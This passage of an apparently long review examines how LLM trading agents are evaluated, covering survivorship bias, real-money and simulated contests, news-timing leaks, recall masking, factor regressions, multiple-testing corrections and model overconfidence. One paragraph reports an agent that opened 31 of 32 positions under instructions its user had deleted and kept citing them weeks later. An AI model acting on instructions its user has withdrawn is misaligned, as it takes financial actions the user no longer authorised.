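A test on Tesla, Netflix, Amazon and Microsoft also suffers from survivorship bias, the error of testing only on companies that survived or succeeded, when an investor at the time could not have known which would. For example, if 90 of 100 companies double in value over a decade and ten go bankrupt, the average return is 80%, but a researcher who tests only the 90 that still exist will measure 100%. Picking today's most famous companies is a stronger version of the same error, because they became famous by rising in value.

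To avoid this, Li, Kim and colleagues chose shares from lists of the companies in the S&P 500 at the time, including those that later left the stock market. They used four selection rules, one of which picked five companies at random for each period. Across the 91 companies picked at random, buying and holding returned 6.7% a year with a Sharpe ratio of 0.32. FinAgent returned 4.5% with a ratio of 0.09, and FinMem lost 0.1% with a ratio of −0.25. Among companies picked for their recent gains, FinAgent returned more than buying and holding (14.0% against 9.9%), but its Sharpe ratio was again far lower. The researchers found that the agents took too little risk in rising markets and too much in falling ones.

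The agents ran on GPT-4o models, so nearly all of the twenty years tested came before the training cutoff, and recall could have helped them. They still did worse than buying and holding, and would probably do no better on data the models had not seen. This result seems at odds with *Profit Mirage*, where the same FinMem and FinAgent apparently profited from recall. One possible explanation is that GPT-4o recalls small companies and distant years badly. Another is that the agents often did not use what the model had memorized, just as GPT-4o did no better than chance when asked to "forecast" index values it knew.

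### Forward tests with simulated money

Researchers began running agents on new data in 2025. The table combines reports of these tests from Yu and colleagues, Xu and colleagues, Nguyen and Pham, and Ren and colleagues. All the portfolios were simulated, and StockBench replayed past dates instead of running live.

| Test | Period | What the models traded | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFund | 24 trading days, March to April 2025 | A share fund | One of nine models made money while the S&P 500 fell 6.9% |
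| StockBench | March to June 2025 | Dow Jones shares | Most models lost to buying and holding in the first version and beat it in the second |
| LiveTradeBench | 50 days in 2025 | 15 US shares and ten prediction-market bets | Models with high general rankings did not trade better |
| Agent Market Arena | August to September 2025 | Two shares and two cryptocurrencies | The agent's design mattered more than the model |

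DeepFund's result is less bad than it sounds, because counting profitable models mixes skill with the direction of the market. A model that lost 3% in those weeks would have beaten the index by almost four points. However, the test left out transaction fees, which would have lowered every score.

StockBench shows how much a conclusion can depend on the baseline used for comparison. In the revised version, buying and holding returned only 0.4% over four months and fell as much as 15.2% from its peak. An agent could have beaten that return by staying out of the market and holding government bills, which at 4% a year would have earned about 1.3%. In March 2026, Nguyen and Pham still cited the earlier finding that most agents lost to buying and holding. The earlier and revised results both come from post-cutoff dates in the main test, but Xu and colleagues found conflicting dates for StockBench's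 two additional market periods, so they could not confirm that every test was free of recall.

Ren and colleagues compared 21 models in LiveTradeBench. GPT-4.1 had the best return on shares but lost more than 30% on Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade contracts on events. The researchers charged no fees, ignored the gap between buying and selling prices, and assumed that an agent's trades would not affect prices. That last assumption is reasonable for Apple shares but less so for bets on Polymarket.

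Ren and colleagues report a similar lack of connection between general ability and trading results in AI-Trader, another live benchmark, where controlling risk made results hold up across markets. In NextFund, the ranking of models changed from quarter to quarter. These changes may reflect luck or a real fit between a model's style and a particular market, and a few quarters of data are not enough to tell which.

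### Agents trading real money

The start-up Nof1 ran the Alpha Arena cryptocurrency contest from 18 October to early November 2025, giving six models $10,000 each. The models received prices and order data but no news, and could borrow up to 20 times their stake. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), a Chinese review of the contest, lists the final returns. Qwen3-Max gained 22.3% and DeepSeek V3.1 gained 4.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 30.8%, Grok 4 lost 45.3%, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 56.7% and GPT-5 lost 62.7%. The six models lost 28% on average.

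Qwen made 43 trades in the 17 days, while Gemini made 238 and paid fees on each. Protos, in *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*, noted that Claude rarely bet on falling prices, while Grok, GPT-5 and Gemini did so more often. These trading patterns might describe a model better than its profit in one season, but the prompt's instructions may also have shaped them.

The next round began on 20 November 2025 and lasted about two weeks. Eight models traded tokens that tracked US technology shares in four contests. One had no special conditions, one required defensive trading, one showed models how their rivals were doing, and one allowed high leverage. According to a Bloomberg report carried by ThinkAdvisor (2026), the models as a group lost about a third of their capital, and only six of the 32 results were profitable. Grok 4.20 achieved the best result in the contest that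 showed models their rivals' performance, making 158 trades. Qwen, which had traded carefully and won the first round, made 1,418 trades under the same prompt.

In May 2026, Nof1 was preparing a second season of Alpha Arena that would give the models web search and more time to reason. It had not started by late November, so the latest results are for models that are now about a year old.

More recent evidence, from a much larger sample, comes from DX Research Group, a lab that runs trading platforms for agents. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes two groups of user-configured agents. In the first, 3,505 accounts traded memecoins (cryptocurrencies based on internet jokes) with real money for 21 days from 26 February 2026, all using the same Qwen model. Only 16.2% of accounts made a profit, and the typical account ended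 with about half of its starting value. The platform charged 2.3% on every swap, a fee that few strategies could overcome.

In the second group, which the laboratory followed from June to August 2026, 500 to 599 agents traded derivatives at live prices, mostly with simulated money. Fees were far lower, but the agents still lost $217,000 over the first seven weeks, and would have lost $148,000 without fees. In a four-day comparison, 41% of their completed trades made a profit, against 50% for human retail traders on the same exchange. The human sample came from a leaderboard, which may over-represent successful traders, but the simulation charged nothing for price slippage or holding positions, so the agents' true results would probably have been worse.

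Barton and colleagues compared eight trading styles, six prompt templates and nine groups of users, and found none with an edge. The agents were particularly weak at closing positions. Of 6,400 closed positions, 43% had moved at least 3% in the agent's favour within a day, but almost half of those still closed at a loss. A fixed rule that sold after a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have improved the result by 39 basis points per position, but none of the 16 exit rules the researchers tested made the agents profitable.

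The agents' memory caused trouble even without any leak of future data. One agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under instructions that its user had deleted, and was still citing those instructions three weeks later. Agents that wrote to memory more often also tended to earn less, though this might be because confused or losing agents write more notes.

A better model might not have helped much. In June 2026 the laboratory replayed 416 recorded trading situations with Claude Fable 5 and two Qwen 3.7 models, and found no measurable difference in the quality of their decisions. Running Claude cost $204, compared with $8 for one of the Qwen models. The situations covered only seven days, so the test could have missed a modest advantage.

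### What a live test settles

An agent in a live test cannot profit by recalling the outcome. If it trades real money, the result also reflects actual prices and fees, which researchers must estimate in a simulation. However, *AlphaForgeBench* (2026) points out that nobody can rerun a live test to check it. Repeat runs would be useful because results vary even under identical conditions. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) found that two backtest runs of the same model ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average.

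Because the standard error is approximately 1/√T, a test must last about (2 / Sharpe ratio)² years to put a Sharpe ratio two standard errors above zero. For a ratio of 1, which most investors would consider very good, that is four years. Lopez-Lira and Tang's overnight headline strategy, with a ratio of 2.97 before costs, would have needed more than five months. To reach the same threshold, a model would have needed a ratio of about 9 over the 17 days of Alpha Arena's first round, and about 6.5 over DeepFund's 24 trading days. Developers usually replace a model long before four years have passed, so a live test that is long enough will often end after the model has gone out of use.

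Adding models, trades or shares to a test over the same days does little to shorten the wait for enough evidence. Barton and colleagues therefore treat the market day as the unit of evidence. When they counted every position as independent, their margins of error were about 2.5 times too narrow, so 6,400 positions carried only about as much information as 1,000 independent ones.

Contests with many entrants also produce winners by chance. At least one model made money in each of the 11 trading arenas tracked by the blog Flat Circle, but the median model made money in only two. If each of eight models had an independent 19% chance of a profit, the rate in Alpha Arena's second round, there would be an 81% chance that at least one made money and topped the leaderboard.

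The poor record of public arenas may also understate what professionals can do. Jim Moran, who writes Flat Circle, told Bloomberg that the same agents should do better inside a top hedge fund, with the fund's own research and better execution. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, argues in *When AI Trading Works, You Won't Hear About It* that a successful trader would keep quiet. Nobody can check that claim from public data. He also considers the results so far "indistinguishable from random".

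Models have done better on narrower tasks. In a benchmark run by Intelligent Alpha, an investment firm, ChatGPT correctly predicted the direction of earnings estimates 68% of the time in the fourth quarter of 2025. The firm has an interest in the result because it runs a fund based on language models, and the figure means little without the success rate of a simple guess for comparison.

### What published studies leave out

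Readers can judge a claimed profit only if the researchers report how they tested it. In November 2026, Xu and colleagues reviewed 18 studies of trading agents and related systems against six reporting requirements. To fully meet the requirement on model memory, for example, a study had to identify each model version and show that its training ended before the test began, or use another control such as a date-limited model. To fully meet the costs requirement, it had to include commissions and at least one other cost, such as the gap between buying and selling prices.

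| Requirement | Studies it applied to | Full report | Partial report | No report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When information became available | 14 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| What the model could have memorized | 16 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| How the researchers chose the assets | 14 | 0 | 11 | 3 |
| Trading costs | 14 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| How they chose settings, and repeated runs | 16 | 0 | 15 | 1 |
| Results for separate market periods | 14 | 6 | 6 | 2 |

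The review is inconsistent about the last row. Its text counts four full reports, because it rates FinCon and TiMi as partial.

Future information can enter a test before the agent makes any trade. FinCon considered only companies with more than 800 news articles across the training and test periods combined, so a company's coverage during the test period helped decide whether it was included. CryptoTrade justified its choice of cryptocurrencies with market values from June 2024, although its main tests covered 2023. The paper discussed GPT-3.5's training cutoff but also ran its agent on GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

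The choice of settings can inflate results in the same way. FinMem's developers tried several attitudes to risk and kept the one with the highest return during the test period. They also ran five trials, but repeating a test does not correct for choosing a setting based on the test results. None of the 18 studies corrected statistically for the number of settings tried.

The tests were also short. Of ten studies that used real market prices and gave complete dates, eight ran no continuous test of a year or more. Nguyen and Pham trace the Sharpe ratios of 5.60 to 8.21 reported for TradingAgents to three months of a rising market in early 2024. Xu and colleagues cite a later reproduction on five stocks over a year, in which the ratio was 0.43 before costs and 0.22 after.

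Xu and colleagues chose their sample by hand, so their counts do not describe the whole field. They also did not rerun any of the agents, and a missing report does not prove that a profit was false. But 11 of the 16 studies did not report what their models could have memorized, so a reader usually cannot tell whether a published return came from before or after the model's training cutoff.

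## Separating stock-picking skill from news timing, market exposure and luck

Testing an agent on dates after its training cutoff stops it from trading on recalled outcomes, but a profit could still come from seeing news too early in the backtest, holding shares while the market rose, or luck. Wang built a backtest called rta-bench-1 to measure these effects separately and ran it 91 times in total across six small or mid-size models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Llama 3.2 3B, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Stronger models might do better.

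### How rta-bench-1 works

The agents trade stocks of 56 large US companies in three periods: 2020, 2022, and 1 January to 11 November 2026. A fund tracking the S&P 500 gained 17.2% in 2020, when the market crashed and rebounded, lost 18.6% in 2022, and gained 12.1% in the 2026 period. All six models have training cutoffs after 2022, so any of them might recall the two earlier periods.

An agent starts with $100,000, may hold up to ten stocks and cannot borrow or sell short. After every fifth market close, it receives readings on the market, its holdings, price indicators for each stock and up to three recent headlines per company. It replies with orders, and the software fills them at the next day's opening price and charges trading costs.

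Wang runs each period twice, once with real names and once "blind". In a blind run, companies become codes such as S01, dates become day numbers, and all prices start at 100. The software also masks company names, well-known products and dates in headlines. In both versions, agents see only headlines published before the close at which they decide. If a headline has a date but no time, the software holds it back until the end of that day.

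Wang then checks that no later information reached the agent. The check replays the model's recorded answers on copies of the market in which random prices and headlines replace everything after a chosen day. If any prompt up to that day changes, the backtest has a leak. To test the check, Wang planted four kinds of leak in each of 12 runs, such as adding the next day's return to the prompt. When the chosen days were at fixed points in the period, the check missed every one-day leak in 2026 because the agents did not trade on any of those days. It caught all 48 leaks when Wang used the agents' decision days instead.

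### A headline at five past four

The US stock market closes at 16:00 New York time, and many companies report their results soon afterwards. Suppose a share closes at $100 and the company announces good profits at 16:05. Investors react in evening and early-morning trading, and *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) notes that prices absorb much of this kind of news in those hours. The share opens at $103 the next day and closes at $102.90.

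Many backtests match headlines to prices by calendar date, which pairs the 16:05 headline with that day's $100 close. The simulated strategy buys at $100, five minutes before the headline came out, and records a 2.9% gain. A real trader who bought at the next open would have lost 0.1%.

Wang measured the size of this error with a simple rule on 2026 headlines. The rule buys a share for one day after a company beats forecasts or raises its outlook, and sells it short after a miss or a cut. With news matched by calendar date, it earned 32.0 basis points per trade. With news matched by publication time and trades at the next open, it lost 6.7. The difference came from 178 headlines published after the close, which earned 103.0 basis points each by calendar date and lost 8.3 by publication time. If each produced one of the 444 trades, the other 266 lost about 16 basis points on average by calendar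 date, so the apparent profit came entirely from news the trader could not yet have read.

The same error can make whole categories of news appear to predict returns. GPT-5.6 Luna sorted the headlines from all three periods into 11 types, each either good or bad for the share. When headlines were dated by calendar day, 5 of the 22 combinations were statistically significant predictors of the next day's return, but none were when publication time was used. For bad earnings news, the move in the expected direction shrank from 0.79% to 0.08%.

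Other timing errors range from severe to almost harmless. In *When Alpha Disappears*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) changed one rule at a time in backtests that used only prices. Some strategies bought at a day's opening price after seeing that day's high, low and close, which raised their Sharpe ratios by 4 to 26 points. Buying at the same day's close instead of waiting for the next open, as the rules required, changed the ratio by less than 0.5. This error may matter more for strategies that trade on news, because an evening headline, unlike a signal computed from closing prices, can contain information from after the close.

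Giving a model a headline early also does little harm if the simulated trade still happens at the next open, because that price already reflects the news. Wang gave GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash the evening's headlines before they decided, without changing the trading rule, and their returns were 1.4 points lower on average, a difference that chance could easily explain. *Financial Language Models as Applied Artificial Intelligence Systems for News-Based Trading* (2026) uses a stricter rule, under which any article released after the market opens at 09:30 counts only towards returns that start on the next trading day.

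Correctly timed headlines brought no measurable gain either. All five models that traded regularly preferred companies with good news, but when Wang removed the headlines for GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash, their returns barely changed (−0.3 points, 95% interval −3.4 to +2.7). Swapping in another company's headlines made no significant difference (−2.2 points, interval −5.3 to +1.1). Wang's agents traded once a week in some of the world's most closely watched companies. Lopez-Lira and Tang's strategy traded daily and did best in small companies, where prices absorb news more slowly.

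Even among the large companies, GPT-5.6 Luna's ratings of correctly timed headlines weakly predicted the next day's return. But trading on those ratings would have meant replacing 82% of the top-rated stocks every day, and costs of 2.7 basis points per purchase or sale would have wiped out the gain.

### Taking out market exposure

To separate exposure from alpha, Wang fits a regression to each run's daily returns:

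return above the safe rate = alpha + b₁ × market + b₂ × size + b₃ × growth + b₄ × momentum + error

Each factor is a return that an investor could earn without choosing individual companies. For example, the size factor is the return of small companies minus the return of the S&P 500 fund, and the momentum factor is the return of recent winners minus the return of recent losers. The coefficients measure how strongly the portfolio moved with each factor, and b₁ is the portfolio's beta.

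Claude Haiku 5.5 beat the market by 20 percentage points in 2022 without showing stock-picking skill. It gained 1.4% while the S&P 500 fund lost 18.6%, but it traded only four times all year and kept nearly all its money in government bills. Its beta was 0.01 and its alpha was zero.

None of the 91 runs had a significant alpha, and the largest t-statistic was 1.79. But one year of daily returns is a short sample. The typical standard error was 7.2 percentage points a year, so an agent would have needed an alpha of about 14% a year to reach significance, which very few professional investors achieve. The average alpha over all runs is better evidence. It was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to +0.1%, so these agents probably had no useful average edge in these three markets.

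In the median run, exposures made up 78% of the total when Wang added the sizes of the return's parts, ignoring their signs. For example, if the market contributed 6 points, growth stocks −1 and alpha −2, the return is 3 points, but the sizes add up to 9, and exposures account for 7 of those, or 78%. The other 22% is therefore not alpha's share of the profit, since alpha reduced the profit in this example.

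A factor regression doesn't remove survivorship bias. Wang's list holds today's 56 largest companies, and holding all of them equally in 2020 would have returned 40.1%. The agents' purchases beat the S&P 500 fund by an average of 1.01% over the next 20 trading days, but this is weak evidence of skill because the shares they sold also beat the fund, by 0.94%.

Wang therefore compares each decision with random choices from the same list, replacing the chosen company 1,000 times with a random one from the same sector on the same day. A run with no skill should beat about half of these random versions. The agents' runs beat 54% on average. Seven of the 91 runs were in the top 5% and six in the bottom 5%, where chance would put four or five in each group. When Wang swapped the holdings of whole portfolios in the same way, the agents beat 48% of the random versions.

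Their market timing was worse. At the peak before the 2020 crash, the agents had 69% of their money in shares on average, and at the low on 23 March they had 14%. By the end of June, after most of the rebound, they were back to only 42%.

### Two runs of the same model

In rta-bench-1, a number called the seed determines which code each company gets in a blind run. Two runs of the same model with different seeds ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, over 54 pairs. The codes probably didn't cause this gap, because when Wang repeated runs with the same seed, the results were 5.4 points apart. Most of the variation presumably comes from randomness in the models' answers, though small changes to the program between runs may have added to it.

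GPT-5.6 Luna's six blind runs in 2026 returned between 1.5% and 16.1%, while the S&P 500 fund returned 12.1%. A developer who ran the agent once could have reported trailing the fund by as much as 10.6 percentage points or beating it by as much as 4. The best run had an alpha of 11.1% a year, with a t-statistic of 1.7.

An average gap of 5.2 points implies a standard deviation of about 4.6 points between runs, if returns are roughly normally distributed. A researcher would need about 11 runs of each model to distinguish two whose true returns differ by 4 points. The best and worst models of 2026 were 8.7 points apart, so most of the others were too close to rank. Repeating runs averages out only the model's own randomness, because every run trades through the same market.

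*AlphaForgeBench* reports that models produced different sequences of trades on identical data, even at the setting meant to remove randomness. They also often reversed a trade almost at once, despite instructions to hold for a minimum time. The paper proposes having the model write a trading strategy as computer code instead, which gives the same trades every time it runs on the same data.

Models also differ in how consistent their choices are. When Barton and colleagues repeated the same trading situations three times and required a trade, Claude Fable 5 changed its choice in 35% of the situations, and two Qwen 3.7 models changed theirs in 90% to 95%. The choices that stayed the same earned no more than those that changed.

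### Recall that didn't help the agents

Wang also tested whether the models remembered the periods they traded. Wang gave GPT-5.6 Luna only a company's name and a 20-day window in 2022 and asked how the share moved. The rank correlation between its answers and the actual moves was 0.69, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always choosing the more common direction. For dates after its training cutoff, the correlation was 0.25, too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also recalled 2022 well (0.52), but Llama 3.2 3B did not (0.06).

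Wang then gave GPT-5.6 Luna market data, with and without real names, and asked it to forecast the next 20 days. Including the names made the forecasts slightly worse, lowering the AUC by 0.047. The model had memorized information about 2022 but did not use it for this task.

The trading results support the same conclusion. Over 43 pairs of runs, agents that saw real names earned 1.3 points more than blind ones, but they also had a higher beta in 38 of the pairs, by 0.21 on average. The table gives the averages for GPT-5.6 Luna from Wang's list of runs, with six blind and six named runs per period.

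| Period | Return, blind / named | Beta, blind / named | Alpha per year, blind / named |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.9% / 14.4% | 0.30 / 0.71 | −8.4% / −1.7% |
| 2022 | −3.7% / −9.7% | 0.29 / 0.56 | −3.0% / −0.2% |
| 2026 | 7.8% / 9.1% | 0.35 / 0.73 | 3.5% / 0.6% |

An agent that used its memory of 2022 would have held fewer shares that year. When given real names, GPT-5.6 Luna held more shares and lost six points more than it did without them. Its larger gain with real names in 2020 also came mostly from holding more shares, in a year when the market ended higher.

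The alphas are less reassuring, because agents given real company names had higher alphas than the others in 2020 and 2022, which the model could recall, and lower ones in 2026, which was mostly after its cutoff. Recall of individual companies would produce this pattern, and an average over all 43 pairs would hide it. However, the differences are borderline given the variation between runs, and the agents given real names also traded less than half as often, which could have had a similar effect.

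The test could have missed the use of recall in other ways. Only GPT-5.6 Luna both showed clear recall and traded with real names in the years it remembered, because Sonnet 4.6 traded with real names only in 2026. The blind runs may also not have been fully blind, since few periods other than early 2020 had a fall of a third in 23 trading days. If the blind agents recognised the crash, the comparison understates the effect of recall. But they sold near the bottom, which suggests that they made no good use of anything they recalled.

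Results can depend on how a company runs the model. Jia found that the main measure of hindsight changed when the same model ran at a different numerical precision.

A model that remembers a period doesn't necessarily profit from it. The LAP test linked recall to better headline ratings, and five agents earned much less after their model's cutoff. But Wang's agents had no alpha in the remembered years, so there was none for recall to inflate. A researcher who wants to know whether recall affected a particular agent has to test that agent on its own task.

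### Masked trading on Chinese stocks

In *From Knowing to Doing*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which are stronger than the models in Wang's test. Their benchmark, KTD-Fin, covers the CSI 300, an index of large companies listed in mainland China. Agents see prices and trading volumes but no news.

There are four levels of masking. "Bright" shows real company codes and dates, "stock-blind" hides the companies, "date-blind" hides the dates, and "blinded" hides both. When an agent asks a tool for a company's prices, the software converts any masked code or date to the real one, queries the database, and masks the results before returning them.

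In one experiment, an agent using the model Step-3.5-Flash received only a list of company codes and the state of its account. It traded and lost 0.16% when the codes were real, but kept its money in cash when they were masked. When the agent could also see prices, its explanations still depended on the codes. It called one company a "liquor leader" when the codes were real, which it could not have learned from the price data, but discussed only returns and volatility when they were masked. The agent was trading partly on what the model remembered about the companies, but it did not profit from doing so.

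Zhu and colleagues tested the masking by asking each of the ten models to identify the company and date behind 200 masked snapshots. The best model named the right company 3.0% of the time. When models could list five companies, none both included the right one and came within seven trading days of the date more than 1.5% of the time. The researchers take this as evidence that masking works.

The masking left some clues. Random guessing would name the right company only 0.3% of the time and place 1.9% of snapshots within seven trading days of the true date. GLM-5.1 placed 16% within that window. An agent also sees many snapshots, and each company keeps the same code for the whole run, so the agent could gradually recognise a company or a famous rally.

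In the main test, the ten agents traded on fully masked data from January 2024 to April 2026. Five beat the index, which gained 36.9%. Zhu and colleagues then split each day's return into three parts. A regression across all the companies in the index estimates the return they shared that day and the return linked to each of nine styles, such as momentum and volatility. The remainder is specific to the company. If a share rose 3% when the market contributed 1% and its styles 1.5%, the remaining 0.5% is specific to the company, and an agent with half its money in that share earned 0.25% from stock selection.

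| Model | Total | Stock selection | Market | Styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.8 | 0.2 | 35.0 | 16.6 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 70.3 | −0.7 | 41.8 | 29.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.9 | −14.9 | 40.0 | 11.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.4 | −38.5 | 38.3 | 23.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | −23.7 | −77.8 | 32.1 | 22.0 |

These figures are percentage points over the whole period. They differ from the headline returns (61.3% for GPT-5.5, for example), probably because the split averages repeated runs and adds daily returns without compounding. Selection was negative for nine of the ten models and slightly positive for Claude Opus 4.7. The split uses the agent's actual holdings each day, so it can track changes in exposure that Wang's regression averages over the whole run.

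The largest selection losses may partly reflect trading costs. The four models with the worst selection also traded the most, with two turning over about 100 times their portfolio's value in a year. At 5 basis points on purchases and 15 on sales, that turnover would cost around 10% a year, or 22 points over the whole test. If the split counts trading costs as part of selection, they would account for a good deal of Gemini's selection loss but much less of Kimi's.

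Zhu and colleagues also compared real and masked names for three more models over ten short periods. All three had a typical return 1.0 to 1.3 percentage points higher with real names, which could be a small benefit from recall. But masking also made Claude Opus 4.7 trade more than three times as often, and the extra trading costs alone would explain about 0.9 points of the gap between its returns.

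### Correcting for the number of strategies tried

To correct for the lucky results that come from trying many strategies and reporting the best, Gencay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, used the deflated Sharpe ratio, which Bailey and López de Prado introduced in 2014. It starts from the best Sharpe ratio to expect if none of the strategies has any skill:

threshold = s × [0.42 × z(1 − 1/N) + 0.58 × z(1 − 1/(2.72 × N))]

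Here N is the number of strategies tried, and s is the standard deviation of their Sharpe ratios. z(p) is the value that a normally distributed variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below with probability p. When N is 102, the part in brackets is 2.54.

Gencay asked GPT-4.1 to invent 100 strategies from a fixed list of price indicators, none of which used future data. Software recorded every backtest, which gave 102 trials including reference strategies. The best strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69 for 2017 to 2021, compared with 1.15 for simply holding all the stocks. The highest Sharpe ratio expected from luck alone across that many trials was 1.21, which implies that the standard deviation of Sharpe ratios across trials was about 0.48. With the same standard deviation, this threshold would be 0.75 after 10 trials and 1.84 after 10,000.

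The deflated ratio measures how convincingly the result exceeds the threshold. Ignoring a small adjustment for the shape of the returns, the calculation is (1.69 − 1.21) × √5 years ≈ 1.07, which gives a confidence of 0.86, below the usual 0.95. If GPT-4.1 had proposed only this one strategy, the threshold would have been zero and the confidence above 0.999.

Later data supported the caution. From 2022 to 2025 the strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 0.18 and earned 4.7%, compared with 40.8% for holding the stocks. Claude Sonnet 5's best strategy lost 29% over the same four years. The model's training data covered nearly all of that period, so recall could have helped it.

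The correction can also reject strategies that work. In five shorter searches, GPT-4.1 found strategies that all made 26% to 33% from 2022 to 2025, but none passed the test. They earned less than holding the stocks, and Gencay notes that failing the test means only that the evidence is too weak. Someone who writes down a single strategy before seeing any results avoids the correction. Gencay did this with a human trader's rules for gold, which had made 34% from 2007 to 2016 but lost 13% over the next nine years.

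Trials are easy to miscount. In an example from Xu and colleagues, four prompts combined with three memory settings make 12 versions. A developer who runs each version five times has 12 candidates when choosing the best average, but 60 when choosing the best single run. The count must also include abandoned versions, so a developer who didn't record them cannot reconstruct it later.

The correction does not protect against leaked information. Gencay gave one strategy the next day's returns, and its Sharpe ratio was 34.7 in the first period and 51.5 in the second. The strategy passed the test with a confidence of 1.00.

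## Overconfident models and trusting investors

A backtest inflated by recall or luck leads a trader to overestimate how often a model is right. A model's stated confidence can also be too high, and someone who asks a chatbot about a share often has little else to judge the answer by. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it gives each of 100 events a 70% probability, about 70 of them happen.

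### Confidence on questions the models could not recall

Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested the calibration of five models with a benchmark, KalshiBench. Its questions come from Kalshi, a US exchange where people trade contracts on yes-or-no events. Nel chose 300 questions whose outcomes became known after 1 October 2025, the latest training cutoff among the models. Each model answered yes or no and then gave a number from 0 to 100 for its confidence that the answer was "yes". The prompt told the models to be calibrated and explained what that meant.

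All five were overconfident. The table compares how often each model was right with its average confidence in the more likely answer.

| Model | Right | Average confidence | Gap in points | Wrong when over 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 73.8% | 4.5 | 20.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 73.7% | 9.4 | 14.7% |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 79.4% | 12.3 | 31.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.3% | 80.1% | 14.8 | 27.7% |
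| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 81.7% | 16.0 | 32.4% |

Always answering "no" would have been right 60% of the time, so the models had some skill, but much less than their confidence implied.

Nel's conclusion that extra reasoning makes calibration worse is also doubtful. It rests on the expected calibration error, which sorts forecasts into ten groups by stated probability and averages the gap in each group between that probability and the share of events that happened. GPT-5.2, at its highest reasoning setting, had the largest error, 0.395, against 0.120 for Claude. But GPT-5.2 answered "no" to 231 questions and put the probability of "yes" below 50% for only one. It probably gave its confidence in its own answer instead of the probability of "yes", so a confident, correct "no" counted as a large error. DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen showed the same mismatch to a lesser degree. The table avoids most of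 this problem, and there GPT-5.2 has a smaller gap than Qwen. Nel also compared different models, whereas a fair test would run the same model with more and with less reasoning.

The same confusion affects Nel's finding that only Claude beat a constant forecast of 40%, the share of questions whose answer was "yes".

### Results for 2026 models

Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, tested whether newer models give better probabilities. They gave six models only the text of 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. On questions resolved from the end of June 2025, the four Claude models had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192 (lower is better), while a constant forecast of the average outcome scored about 0.216. Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly worse than the older Opus 4.1. The comparison may have favoured the newer models, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a stated cutoff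 of January 2026 and could have recalled some outcomes from late 2025.

The models in that test had no access to news. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) let eight models, including GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, research 287 questions as of 1 July 2026. The software returned only web pages and archived documents that it judged to date from before that day. Without search, the best model's squared error was about 19% lower than that of a constant 50% forecast. The best result with search was 31% lower. Models that read more pages improved more with search. Claude Opus 5.5, the most accurate without search, read less than one page per question and improved little.

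On the 54 questions that people also traded on Polymarket, the leading models were about as accurate as the market price. This is strong forecasting, but a trader can't profit just by matching the price. On about a quarter of all the questions, the agents did worse on average than a 50% forecast. For example, some agents trusted unofficial reports over newer official statements or followed a public consensus that turned out to be wrong.

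Wang and colleagues point out that a good score of this kind does not guarantee calibration. A model can separate likely events from unlikely ones well and still state probabilities that are too extreme. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) found this pattern in four models that forecast the tournament's 104 matches. The models made similar predictions and none beat the betting market, but they differed sharply in calibration and in how carefully they bet.

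Developers can improve calibration by training for it. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) describes an open Qwen model that was trained on about 2,100 forecasting questions and rewarded for good forecasts. Its calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128, below that of every leading model in the comparison, including Claude Opus 4.5. The error also fell by 30% to 40% in the other versions of the experiment, so overconfidence is probably not a fixed limit of these models.

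### What overconfidence costs a trader

Calibration matters for trading because confidence often determines the size of a bet. The Kelly rule gives the share of capital to stake on a series of bets so that the capital grows as fast as possible in the long run. For an even-money bet, which pays a profit equal to the stake, the rule is:

stake = 2p − 1

Here p is the probability of winning. At 50% the bet has no advantage and the stake is zero.

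Suppose a model states 90% confidence but is right 60% of the time. A trader who believes the model stakes 2 × 0.9 − 1 = 80% of capital on each bet, when the correct stake is 20%. A win multiplies the capital by (1 + stake) and a loss multiplies it by (1 − stake), so the expected growth per bet, measured in logarithms, is:

growth = 0.6 × ln(1 + stake) + 0.4 × ln(1 − stake)

The expected log growth per bet is 0.6 × 0.588 − 0.4 × 1.609 = −0.29 with the 80% stake and 0.6 × 0.182 − 0.4 × 0.223 = +0.02 with the 20% stake. With the same forecasts, after ten bets with six wins and four losses, $10,000 would shrink to $544 with the larger stake and grow to $12,231 with the smaller one.

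The larger stake has a higher average gain, 16% per bet, because a rare long winning streak would pay an enormous amount. But most people who kept betting this way would lose nearly everything.

Much smaller errors can also eliminate growth. When the true probability is 60%, growth falls to zero at a stake of about 39%, which is the Kelly stake for a stated confidence of just under 70%. Ten points of overconfidence are enough to cancel the advantage. Three of Nel's five models had larger gaps than that, although the calculation assumes even-money bets, which real markets rarely offer. Many traders stake only half the Kelly amount to be safe, but in this example that is half of 80%, or 40%, which still gives no growth.

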